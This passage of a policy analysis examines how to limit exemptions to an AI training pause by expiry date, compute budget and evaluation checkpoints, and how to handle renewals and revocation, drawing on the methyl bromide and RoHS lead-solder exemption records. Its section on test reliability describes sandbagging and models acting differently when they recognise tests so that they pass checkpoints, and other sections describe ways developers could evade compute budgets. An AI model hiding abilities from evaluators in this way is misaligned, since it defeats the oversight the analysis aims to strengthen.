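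Abandoned runs need the same treatment. The draft's limits apply to each training run, but its definitions do not cover whether a second attempt is a new run. A developer that gave up at 6e24 FLOP and started again with a fresh budget could use 1.6e25 in total, and could apply what it learned from the failure. The draft does include large-scale searches for the best training settings if they update a model's weights, so at least some trial runs were evidently meant to count.

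Synthetic data, which is text that one AI model writes for another to learn from, is harder to cover with a compute budget. Generating it changes no weights, so it falls outside the draft's definition of a training run. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. If an existing model with 200 billion weights wrote all 8.3 trillion tokens for the medical run, it would use about 3.3e24 FLOP, none of which would count against the budget.

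AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that a company could get around its own proposals for slowing American AI companies by paying an outside firm to generate data and send back a filtered and graded version. Companies could also stockpile data during a pause and use it afterwards. The paper proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers. That may be too strict for a medical model, which could have good reasons to use synthetic patient records. Regulators could instead require the exemption holder to declare all such data and count the operations that produced it against the compute budget, but this works only if the supplier also keeps records that inspectors can examine.

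The same loophole exists in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. The draft lists reinforcement learning as training but does not specify whether the count includes the operations spent on the attempts, which can be a large share of the total, or only those that adjust the weights. If the attempts do not count, the holder has a strong incentive to run as many as possible and to run them on someone else's chips.

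Finally, the holder may want to keep improving the model after the main run. The medical cluster could reach the draft's post-training cap of 1e23 FLOP in about seven hours. The definitions don't count successive runs together, so 20 runs at the cap could add 2e24 FLOP, a fifth of the original budget. Inspectors would have to approve each run and might refuse, but a clearer rule would attach a single budget to the weights, covering the main run and every later change to the model or its copies.

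### Parked runs and better methods

Even if compute is counted perfectly, a budget with no end date lets the holder stop training, keep a snapshot of the model, and resume when better training methods are available. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of three a year, with a range of two to six. After two years, 1e25 FLOP could therefore achieve what would have required between 4e25 and 3.6e26 FLOP when the exemption was granted.

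Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A holder that suspended its run just before such a discovery would gain a lot.

How much a developer gains by pausing a run depends on when it pauses. Suppose the medical developer uses 1e24 FLOP on an early version and saves the other 9e24 for two years. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the remaining budget will be equivalent to 8.1e25 FLOP at the original efficiency. The developer would gain much less if it paused with only 1e24 left, and some new methods may require starting again from scratch, so a rational holder would pause early.

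The November 2025 MIRI report includes a partial safeguard. Runs above the monitored threshold may use only techniques on an approved list, and the agency agrees in advance to a set of small changes the developer may make during training. A developer returning after two years with a new method would first need the agency's approval. But the safeguard weakens as the list grows, and better data could improve the model without any new technique.

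LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends pairing any compute threshold with a way to update it. For an exemption, the authority could shrink the unused budget over time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the budget would have to shrink by about 9% a month to offset the gain. Epoch AI's range of estimates implies a monthly rate of anywhere from 6% to 14%, so the parties could easily disagree about the right one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expects regulators to find it difficult to keep such criteria up to date. An end date is simpler because it leaves little time for training methods to improve.

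### Evaluation checkpoints

A checkpoint directly tests what the model can do, at least for the abilities someone has thought to test.

The nearest existing practice is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluation as part of a model's whole life cycle. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that developers carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points during development, then a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. Developers set their own trigger points, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand access to models or recall them began on 2 August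 2026.

Developers have combined these triggers in their own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 called for a full assessment once a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is a measure that includes better algorithms.

The EU does not require permission to start a training run, so no permission depends on the results at a trigger point. An exemption would have to go further. The authority would choose the checkpoints and the tests, and the holder could not continue training without passing the tests.

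Checkpoints should be set by compute, because a date would fall at a different stage of training if the holder added chips. Testing the medical model at every doubling from 1.25e24 FLOP would mean checks on about days 4, 7, 15 and 29. There would be no test between days 15 and 29, the half of the run when the model is most capable. Checkpoints every 2.5e24 FLOP would fall on about days 7, 15, 22 and 29. If the model became able to help design a pathogen on day 12, the authority would find out three days later, provided the tests worked.

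Testing also takes time. If the whole cluster waits two days for the results, the holder loses $960,000. If training continues, the model will be 6.8e23 FLOP beyond the tested snapshot when the results arrive. That gap is probably acceptable for early checkpoints. Near the end of the run, it would be better to make the holder wait and to include the lost days in the term.

### How reliable the tests are

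A pass mark for an evaluation checkpoint would be hard to set, even with the best-known measure of AI progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the test suite had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the suite. If an exemption had required a horizon below 20 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether this model passed.

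METR added longer tasks in its November 2026 update, but some of the uncertainty comes from the human completion times that define the scale. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times, as large as the normal variation between people, would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A rule that stopped the run after a tenfold rise would therefore be far stricter for a model starting at 3 minutes than for one starting at 30.

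Benchmarks can also overstate what a model does in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task-length estimates based on METR's method with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the task length found at OpenAI and 41 times that found at Google. Office tasks are often messier than test tasks, so the tests may still be informative, but a threshold taken from a benchmark could stop a harmless model.

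Underestimating a model's abilities is a more worrying error. Those abilities depend partly on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, so a test with poor tools will make the model look weaker than it is. A developer could also train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on the tested skill and having AI systems review the company's research for signs of such training. For biological weapons, however, fine-tuning would mean teaching the model the dangerous skill, so the authority would need a secure place to do it.

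Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, even though no one trained them to. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment for governments, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every checkpoint. This is probably a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than of ability, since a model has to choose to hide an ability but may simply act more carefully when it suspects it is being watched. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a pass, because it shows that the model has the ability being tested for, while a pass may show only that the evaluators did not elicit it.

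The authority will need human experts to write the tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But the newest models have improved on these tasks from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

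It will also need the right to see the evidence and to publish at least its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they relied on redacted material. Other governments in a treaty would probably want to see more than that before accepting that a rival's model had passed.

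### How long the term should be

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported METR's latest estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The table compares this with training efficiency, which is growing more slowly, by a factor of three a year.

| Term | Doublings in time horizon | Growth in time horizon | What 1e25 FLOP is worth by the end |
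|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 0.4 | 1.3 times | 1.1e25 |
| 90 days | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 1.3e25 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times | 1.7e25 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times | 3e25 |
| 2 years | 6.7 | 100 times | 9e25 |
| 5 years | 16.7 | 100,000 times | 2.4e27 |

Stockholm's default term of five years would span nearly 17 doublings if the rate lasted, though it may well not. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week. Sixteen or seventeen more doublings would bring that to about 2,000 years of work. Nobody can base a rule on such a forecast, which is a good reason not to grant an exemption for five years.

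The short-term trend is more reliable. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested. Even a 2.3-fold error in the horizons themselves matters less for choosing a term than its size suggests, because it equals only about four months of progress at the current rate.

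There are better reasons to think 3.6 months is too fast for this purpose. The figure comes from an industry that is not paused and keeps training larger models. Cotra puts the rate from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warns that this may not apply to tasks whose results are hard to check. Naam found that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations predicted. If a pause stopped everything except better training methods, a fixed compute budget would still double in value every seven and a half months.

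The authority can turn any of these rates into a term by deciding how much change it will tolerate before it reviews the case for the exemption. If it will accept one doubling, the term is between 3.6 and 7.5 months. The lower figure is safer, since making the holder reapply too early does less harm than leaving everyone to rely on an outdated judgement.

That is the maximum term, and most runs should get a shorter one. A 45-day term would let the medical run finish with a day to spare even after a 15-day equipment failure. At the maximum term, a frontier run of 8.6 months would need two renewals. The general rules on which kinds of run qualify could last longer, but at METR's rate, time horizons would grow tenfold even between yearly reviews.

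### Whichever limit comes first

A combined rule would end the exemption at whichever limit comes first. For the medical model, the limits might be 45 days, 1e25 FLOP plus 5% for failures, and a failed test at any checkpoint. If the developer doubles its cluster, the compute budget runs out after about 15 days. If it pauses the run, the exemption still ends on day 45. If the model learns something dangerous before the time or compute runs out, a checkpoint test may detect it.

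Combining a date, a compute budget and evaluation checkpoints still leaves gaps. Uncounted synthetic data would improve the model without affecting the date or the budget, and a model that hid an ability could pass the checkpoints.

Adding limits also raises the chance of stopping a good run by mistake. If three limits each had a 5% chance of wrongly ending an exemption, and the chances were independent, about one exemption in seven would end wrongly. Holders would respond by asking for generous margins on all three. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a paper by Cohere, an AI company with an interest in the matter, warns that compute thresholds encourage developers to game the number instead of dealing with the risk. A rule with several limits gives developers more numbers to game, although gaming them all at once is harder.

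AI Futures Project would start with simple rules, such as limits on compute, and move to more demanding ones as governments become able to run them. It considers case-by-case risk assessment the best approach if governments do it well, because it targets the danger directly. But companies can pressure assessors, and a government can use assessments against a company it dislikes. Compute limits apply equally to every company and are easier to verify.

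It makes sense to limit an exemption first by date and compute budget, then by evaluation checkpoints. A date and a budget are easy to combine because the authority already needs to know the size of the run and when it began, and the exemption can end automatically when either limit is reached. Checkpoints depend on human judgement and on tests with known flaws. At least until the tests improve, a poor result should suspend the run while the authority examines it, rather than end the exemption automatically.

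If the parties could agree on only one limit, an early expiry date with a cap on the number of chips would be the best choice. For 45 days on the medical cluster, the likely overrun is about 50% of the planned compute, and the chips could do at most 3.9e25 FLOP, even at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A compute budget without a date is more exact when the exemption is granted, but it becomes more generous every month the holder waits.

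## Reviewing a renewal request and handling late decisions

Some holders will reach the end of their term or compute budget with the work unfinished and ask for more. Reviewing such a request takes five steps:

1. The holder files by a deadline that leaves time for a decision before the exemption expires.
2. The holder proves that it still needs the exemption and has kept to its terms.
3. Independent experts check the evidence and recommend an answer.
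4. The reviewing authority decides and gives reasons.
5. The exemption continues on new terms, or the holder winds up the run in an orderly way.

Two older regimes have long records of renewals. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, lets countries apply each year to continue "critical uses" of methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and stored goods. The European Union's RoHS directive restricts ten hazardous substances in electrical and electronic equipment and allows exemptions of up to five years for most products. Critical-use requests for methyl bromide have fallen almost to nothing, while one of the largest RoHS exemptions stayed in force more than four years past its expiry date because nobody had decided whether to renew it.

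### What the holder has to prove

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the medical developer claims that no smaller model could predict drug interactions as well, and the assessors cannot tell whether this is true. The exemption ends if the developer has to prove the claim, but continues if the authority has to disprove it.

The burden of proof matters more for AI than for most chemicals because the holder has nearly all the evidence, including the weights, the training logs and the results of its own tests. If the burden were on the authority, a holder could improve its chances by handing over less evidence. But proving that no alternative exists is hard and expensive, so putting the burden on the holder would favour large companies with specialist staff over a university hospital. The authority could reduce this advantage by publishing a list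 of the evidence it will accept.

The Montreal Protocol has such a list. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) reproduces the tests, which the parties set in Decision IX/6. Each has a fairly close equivalent for a training run:

| Methyl bromide test | Equivalent for the medical model |
|---|---|
| Going without it would significantly disrupt the market | Stopping would cause a specific and serious loss, such as a long delay to a treatment |
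| No feasible and acceptable alternative exists | No smaller model, and no method without AI, would do the job |
| The user has taken all feasible steps to reduce use and emissions | The holder asks for the least compute that would finish the work, and keeps the weights secure |
| Existing stocks cannot meet the need | No existing model or saved snapshot would do |
| Research on alternatives is under way | The holder is working on a way to manage without the exemption |

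The last test is the most useful at renewal because it gives the authority something to compare with the previous application. A holder that promised to try a smaller model and never did has a weaker case for renewal.

Putting the burden of proof on the applicant achieves little if the authority renews exemptions without adequate evidence. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) .../… of 8.9.2025 amending Directive 2011/65/EU* (2025), the European Commission accepts that applicants for RoHS exemptions bear this burden. Member state experts complained that applicants had provided too little information about lead solder, and said the Commission should grant no exemption without proper evidence. The Commission still renewed the exemption, though only for short terms, and warned that it would have to consider refusal if data were still missing next time.

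From 13 August 2027, the EU will check that applications are complete before reviewing them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2456* (2025), the European Chemicals Agency will normally have 45 days to ask for missing material, and the applicant will have up to 60 days to supply it. The agency must reject an application that is still incomplete. Checking first would also be better for a training pause, because an authority will find it easier to reject an incomplete application in the first week than to stop a nearly finished run over the same gap two months later.

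### Independent assessment

A committee of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the Montreal Protocol's expert body, assesses the methyl bromide requests. In 2024 the committee had 18 members, none from Canada, the only country that applied that year. Members declare their interests and agree on recommendations by consensus. They can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or say they are "unable to assess" the request and ask for more information.

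The committee also works from published standards, which it calls standard presumptions. For example, it accepts up to 20 grams of methyl bromide per square metre for certified plant nurseries. If a country asks for more, the committee cuts the request to the standard rate unless the country has a good reason, such as a national law that requires a higher dose. The parties must approve any change to the standards at their meeting the year before, so neither the committee nor the country can change them during a review.

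An AI authority could set similar standards for computing needs. It might assume six operations per weight for each token and a 5% allowance for equipment failures, and require a holder that wants more to explain why. This would leave assessors more time for the difficult questions of whether the model is needed and whether it has become dangerous.

An AI authority could struggle to find assessors. The panel told governments in 2025 that its work is strictly voluntary and that experts struggle to stay committed for long, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). Volunteers could not review training runs every few weeks, so the authority would need paid staff. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier training run work for the exemption holder or its competitors.

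### The methyl bromide record

Developed countries had to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, except for exempted uses. For that year, they submitted more than 140 exemption requests, which the treaty calls nominations, for about 18,700 tonnes. For 2025, there was one nomination, for 2.85 tonnes. The table covers only developed countries and is based on figures from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel.

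| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 86% |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 84% |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 80% |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 100% |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 92% |
| 2020 | 34 | 34 | 100% |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 100% |

In the early years the parties usually approved about 15% less than countries had asked for. These cuts added up because the committee used the last approved amount as the baseline for the next request. If countries had asked each year for what they received the year before, the cuts alone would have brought the request for 2013 down to about 5,500 tonnes. The actual request was 741 tonnes, so countries had also reduced their requests far beyond the cuts made in review.

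The reviewers were stricter with developing countries, whose ban began in 2015. Argentina, China and Mexico requested 505 tonnes for that year and received 333.

Falling requests do not prove that users switched to alternatives. The panel warns that a country drawing on old stocks can ask for less each year without adopting any substitute. American companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the whole US exemption for 2005, even though a lack of stocks was one of the conditions for an exemption. The panel also points out that these stocks are private property and that owners may hold them for other countries or for uses outside the ban.

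Nobody knows how much is left, because only countries that apply for an exemption have to report their stocks. The committee thinks unreported stocks could still be about 1,000 tonnes, some 350 times the amount allowed under the last exemption. A user with its own supply has no reason to apply, so it never faces a review.

Developers could do the same with snapshots and synthetic data. A company that stops asking for exemptions may have finished with large training runs, or it may be working from material it stored earlier. To tell which, the authority would need every large developer to declare its stored snapshots and datasets, whether or not it applies for an exemption.

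The last exemption was for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. The parties approved 5.261 tonnes for it every year from 2011 to 2020. The exemption lasted partly because the provincial government feared contaminating the groundwater and would not allow the main chemical alternative, chloropicrin. Yet the mixture that the grower already used was one-third chloropicrin, and tests of local wells since 2015 had never detected any. The amount then fell under a step-down plan as the grower moved towards growing plants indoors without soil, and Canada told the panel that it would not apply for 2026.

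It appears to have kept its word. The four volumes listed in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) include no evaluation of critical-use nominations, which the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP reports* lists as necessary "only upon submission of nominations". In November 2026 the parties cut the methyl bromide committee's regular reporting to every two years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

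The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) records that Argentina, which had no exemption, reported methyl bromide consumption of 19.2 tonnes for 2025. That figure is weighted for damage to the ozone layer and equals about 32 tonnes of the gas. Argentina had not yet explained it in August 2026. The explanation may be harmless, since a similar excess in Sri Lanka for 2024 turned out to be for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment of traded goods.

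Quarantine treatment has always been outside the ban, with no expiry date and no renewal. In 2024, 39 parties reported using about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for it. Uses subject to yearly review under the same treaty have nearly disappeared. The lack of reviews is probably not the only reason quarantine use continues on a large scale, since quarantine may be harder to do without. Still, the difference is a reason not to put any kind of training run permanently outside the exemption system.

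### The lead-solder record

Exemption 7(a) under RoHS covers solder that is at least 85% lead, which manufacturers use for joints that must withstand high temperatures. The exemption accounts for thousands of tonnes of lead a year. For most products, it was due to expire on 21 July 2021.

RoHS requires holders to apply for renewal at least 18 months before an exemption expires. Companies applied on 15 and 16 January 2020, less than a week before the deadline. The European Commission began a technical study that October and finished it in February 2022, after the original expiry date. It adopted its decision on 8 September 2025, more than five and a half years after the first applications. The exemption stayed in force throughout, because under RoHS an exemption remains valid until the Commission decides on a timely renewal request.

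The evidence was out of date by the time the Commission decided. The study had concluded that lead-free solder would not be available for every use within three years, and those three years had already passed. The Commission acknowledged the problem and set shorter terms than the maximum. A second study, finished in 2024, had dealt mainly with whether certain categories of equipment needed different terms.

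Companies also had little reason to replace lead quickly. The Commission found that manufacturers of audio components had made progress with lead-free designs, but that other sectors had made only limited efforts to develop substitutes. It also found that companies often relied on the exemption where they had no clear technical need for lead. The delay may not have caused this, but it let companies continue for four more years without having to justify it.

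Lead solder was an unusually slow case, but a decision normally takes 18 to 24 months from the application, according to the European Commission's *Exemptions Procedure*. A holder that applies at the last minute may therefore still be waiting when its exemption expires.

Under the new EU procedure, decisions can still come after an exemption's expiry date. From August 2027, the chemicals agency's committees will have up to 12 months to give their opinions, and the Commission will then have nine months to decide. If both take the full time, a holder that files a complete application on the last permitted day will get its decision three months after expiry. If the application is incomplete at first, the delay could be more than six months. The European Parliament and Council kept the rule that the exemption continues until the decision, but dropped an earlier requirement that the Commission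 normally decide six months before expiry.

### Narrowing an exemption when renewing it

An authority that can only accept or refuse a renewal request in full will usually accept, because refusing may stop useful work along with unnecessary work. Renewing only part of an exemption is often easier to defend.

The lead-solder decision divides the exemption by use. Companies had relied on the same wording since 2003, and technical advisers had proposed splitting the exemption as early as 2016. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/1802* (2025), the old entry ends on 30 June 2027. Seven narrower entries, each with technical conditions, end on 31 December 2027. The entry for audio components, for example, applies only where the temperature exceeds 200°C. The Commission also split an exemption for lead in metal alloys into separate entries for steel, aluminium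 and copper.

The split did not immediately end any use that needed the exemption, because the Commission designed the seven entries to cover everything in the old one and gave companies time to point out uses it had missed. The benefit should come at the next renewal, when companies will need evidence for each use and will no longer be able to keep an unnecessary exemption for loudspeakers by giving strong evidence for lamps. Companies had to apply by 30 June 2026 to renew the seven entries. Any entry with a timely application will stay valid after 2027 if the Commission decides late again.

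Methyl bromide exemptions shrank by quantity instead. Canada's last request was 26% lower than the amount approved for the year before.

The authority can renew a training exemption for fewer uses, under stricter conditions, or both. Suppose a developer's original exemption covers "medical research", and evaluations show that the model helps predict drug interactions but adds little to existing tools for reading scans. The authority could renew the first use and drop the second. It could also limit the new budget to what the developer needs to finish training, exclude training data on pathogens, and require more frequent checkpoints. These conditions should apply to the training itself, since the authority may have little control over the weights afterwards.

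If the authority refuses, the holder needs some time to stop properly. RoHS allows 12 to 18 months after a refusal so that manufacturers can redesign products and use up parts. A training run needs much less time, because the developer can save a snapshot and stop the same day, then spend a few days preserving the logs and giving up the chips. If the medical cluster kept training for 12 months after a refusal, it could do about 1.3e26 FLOP, 13 times the original budget.

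### When the decision is late

Even a well-run authority will sometimes miss its deadline. The rules must specify what happens to the exemption in that case, and each possible default gives somebody a reason to delay.

The first possibility is that the exemption ends automatically if the decision is late, as under the Stockholm and Minamata Conventions. This protects the pause, but it allows an opponent to stop a training run without giving reasons. Under the November 2025 MIRI draft, the United States or China could end the other's exemption by keeping the renewal off the agenda, without using its veto. An understaffed authority could also let an exemption lapse unintentionally.

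The opposite default is automatic continuation, as under RoHS. The United States has a general rule like this in the Administrative Procedure Act, 5 U.S.C. 558(c). If the holder of a federal licence for "an activity of a continuing nature" makes a timely and sufficient application for renewal, the licence does not expire until the agency makes its final decision. The rule protects businesses from losing a licence because an agency is slow, which is fair when the business has met all its legal requirements.

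Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a license for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency is deciding a timely and sufficient renewal application. For a training run, this rule gives the holder a reason to delay. A developer could file at the last minute, answer questions slowly and keep training. The requirement that the application be "sufficient" helps only if the agency enforces it. Lawyers could also dispute whether a single training run is a continuing activity. If Congress wanted a different default for a pause, section 559 of the Act would require it to override the rule expressly in the new law.

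Automatic continuation also favours established developers. The European Commission explains that the RoHS rule applies only to renewals, so a company asking for a new exemption must comply with the ban while it waits. Under a training pause, a developer with an old exemption could keep training during a long delay while a competitor with a better case could not start. The book version of the MIRI draft avoids this inequality but is more dangerous, because a new run can be approved without any review if officials do not respond within 30 days.

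A third default is a short bridging term during which training stops. The holder keeps its exemption, its place in the review and its latest snapshot, but it may not change the weights. If the authority renews the exemption, training resumes where it stopped. If the bridging term ends without a decision, the exemption lapses.

This default suits AI training better than it would suit solder. A factory that cannot use its usual solder may have to stop making the product, and its customers will run out of parts. A training run can resume from a snapshot with almost no technical loss. The main cost is from chips sitting idle. The holder can reduce that cost by renting the chips to someone with permitted work, although it may not get them back on the day it needs them.

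The holder gains nothing from a delay, so it has a good reason to file early and answer questions quickly. An opponent can still delay a run, or end it by waiting until the bridging term is over. To make this harder, the treaty could require the authority to name publicly any government that prevents a vote, and let the holder ask a court or appeals panel to order a decision. The treaty should not allow a second bridging term, because a series of them would become an indefinite suspension that nobody had to justify.

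### A calendar for a 90-day exemption

Suppose the medical exemption has a 90-day term and a budget of 1e25 FLOP. Only half of the 10,000 chips arrive, and training starts on day 40. With 5,000 chips the run takes 58 days instead of 29 and will finish on day 98, eight days too late. The holder can see this coming and files for renewal. The review might then run as follows:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
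| 45 | Deadline for the renewal request |
| 50 | The authority accepts the request as complete or lists what is missing |
| 55 | Last day to supply missing evidence; after this the authority rejects an incomplete request |
| 65 | Assessors test the latest snapshot |
| 75 | Assessors send their report to the holder and the authority |
| 80 | Last day for the holder's reply |
| 85 | The authority decides and gives reasons |
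| 90 | The exemption expires, and training stops unless the authority has renewed it |
| 120 | A bridging term, if there is one, ends |

The snapshot tested on day 65 will have had about 4.3e24 FLOP of training. By day 90 the total will have doubled to 8.6e24. The authority should make the renewal depend on another test around day 90, or it will be approving a model that nobody has tested.

Now suppose the authority is 25 days late and decides on day 110. The three defaults lead to very different results:

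| Default | Whom it favours | Delay it invites | The medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic end | Opponents of the run | Officials or rival governments avoid a decision | Stops on day 90, 86% complete, and needs a new exemption |
| Automatic continuation | The holder | The holder files late and answers slowly | Finishes on day 98, before the decision |
| Bridging term without training | Neither side gets what it wants by waiting, but the holder pays for idle chips | Opponents wait for the term to run out | Stops on day 90, resumes on day 110 if renewed, and finishes on day 118 |

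With automatic continuation, the developer could finish training before the authority decided, and would still have the finished model if the authority refused on day 110. This would happen often because many training runs take only weeks. The bridging term avoids this at a cost of about $4.8 million, if the holder keeps paying for its 5,000 chips during the 20 days.

Even if a treaty allows automatic continuation, it should extend only the expiry date and leave the compute budget unchanged. RoHS does not limit the total amount of lead that companies may use under an exemption. If the full medical cluster had trained without a compute budget for as long as RoHS exemption 7(a) stayed in force past its expiry date, it would have used about 5.2e26 FLOP, or 52 times what the authority originally approved.

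The lead times in the chemical treaties would be too long here. If renewal requests were due 12 months before expiry, as under the Stockholm Convention, the medical developer with a 90-day exemption would have to request a renewal at least nine months before it received the exemption.

Lengthening the exemption would not help, because the evidence would go out of date during the review. At the 3.6-month doubling rate, AI time horizons would grow about tenfold during a 12-month review and 32-fold during the 18-month RoHS lead time. The medical model itself would not become ten times as capable, but a smaller model that was useless for drug research when the holder applied might be good enough by the time of the decision, and an ability that seemed harmless might be dangerous when combined with newer tools. At the same rate, time horizons would grow by just under a third in the 40 days that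 the calendar above allows from filing to decision.

Forty days is very fast by the standards of existing regimes. The technical study alone for a RoHS exemption typically takes about ten months, and the methyl bromide committee took from January to May 2024 to publish an interim recommendation on Canada's last request. An AI authority could work faster if it had already tested the model at earlier checkpoints and had inspectors at the data centre, since the review would mostly update what it knew. If 40 days still proved too short, a longer bridging term would be safer than an earlier filing deadline, because it would let assessors test the model as it was when training stopped.

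### Signs that renewal has become routine

A high renewal rate does not by itself prove that reviews are weak, since holders with poor cases may not apply. The records of methyl bromide, lead solder and the chemical conventions suggest more specific warning signs:

- The authority approves the same amount every time, as the Montreal parties did for the Canadian nursery for ten years.
- The wording stays the same although reviewers have recommended changing it. Nine years passed between the 2016 advice to split the lead-solder exemption and the decision to do so.
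- The authority criticises an application as incomplete and renews the exemption anyway.
- Holders treat the expiry date as a formality. The European Commission tells companies that they normally need not reapply if the date has passed while a review is still open.
- The authority relies on evidence older than the term it is about to grant.
- The decision contains no findings on whether the holder met the tests, as with the three mercury extensions in 2025.
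- The holder has no dated plan for doing without the exemption, or has missed the dates in its last one.

None of these signs is conclusive. The Canadian exemption looked permanent for a decade and then ended, apparently for good. But the authority should have to respond when several appear together. After two renewals on unchanged terms, for example, it could send the next request to a new group of assessors and cut the budget unless the holder showed why it needed the full amount. For a 90-day exemption, that would happen within the first year.

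## Grounds for revoking an exemption during a run

A renewal review comes too late for a problem that appears on day 12 of a 29-day training run. The reviewing authority needs the power to revoke the exemption during the run, and the treaty or law has to list the grounds for doing so. The MIRI drafts contain only parts of such a list, in two rules that do not mention exempted runs. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets the agency refuse a monitored run if the agency's staff do not get enough access to the data. A state that discovers a run above the limits must also halt it, and the run may resume only with the agency's approval.

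A fuller list might have nine grounds. "More likely than not" is the usual standard of proof in civil cases, and "clear evidence" here means a noticeably stricter standard.

| Ground | Holder at fault? | What would show it | How sure the authority should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the compute budget | Yes | Chip logs or power use that do not fit the declared total | More likely than not, after allowing for measurement error |
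| Unapproved change of method | Yes | Differences between the approved code and the code on the cluster | More likely than not that the change matters |
| False statement | Yes | Records that contradict what the holder told the authority | More likely than not for falsehood; clear evidence for deliberate deceit |
| Refusing access to inspectors | Yes | The inspectors' written record | Close to certain, which is easy to achieve |
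| Poor security | Yes | An audit or a staged break-in | More likely than not that the holder missed the agreed standard |
| Dangerous test result | No | Alarms from two different kinds of test | A substantial chance, even below half |
| Theft despite good security | No | Logs of the copying, or a copy found elsewhere | More likely than not that the thief could return |
| New scientific knowledge | No | Results that a separate group has reproduced | Broad agreement among experts that they apply to this kind of run |
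| Lowered threshold | No | The published decision | Certain |

### Why fault matters

The decision to stop a dangerous run should not depend on whether the exemption holder is at fault, because the model is equally dangerous either way. Fault does affect compensation afterwards. A holder that kept to its conditions has lost money for the sake of public safety and can reasonably ask the public to share the cost, but one that broke them has a weak claim.

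Whether the developer was at fault also affects who should keep the weights. An authority that has caught a developer hiding part of its training has little reason to trust that developer's promise to keep the weights sealed. A developer that reported a dangerous result itself is a much better candidate to keep them. The authority should make separate findings on the developer's conduct and on the model's danger, because one does not determine the other.

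If holders lost their compensation whenever a test went badly, they would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. A bad result should therefore count as no-fault if the holder reports it promptly, and as fault if the holder hides it or caused it by breaking a condition, for instance by using pathogen data that the exemption excluded.

A federal AI bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress would give independent evaluators 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The medical cluster would use about a tenth of its compute budget in that time, so a 24-hour deadline, with training stopped in the meantime, would suit an exempted run better.

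### Grounds that involve fault

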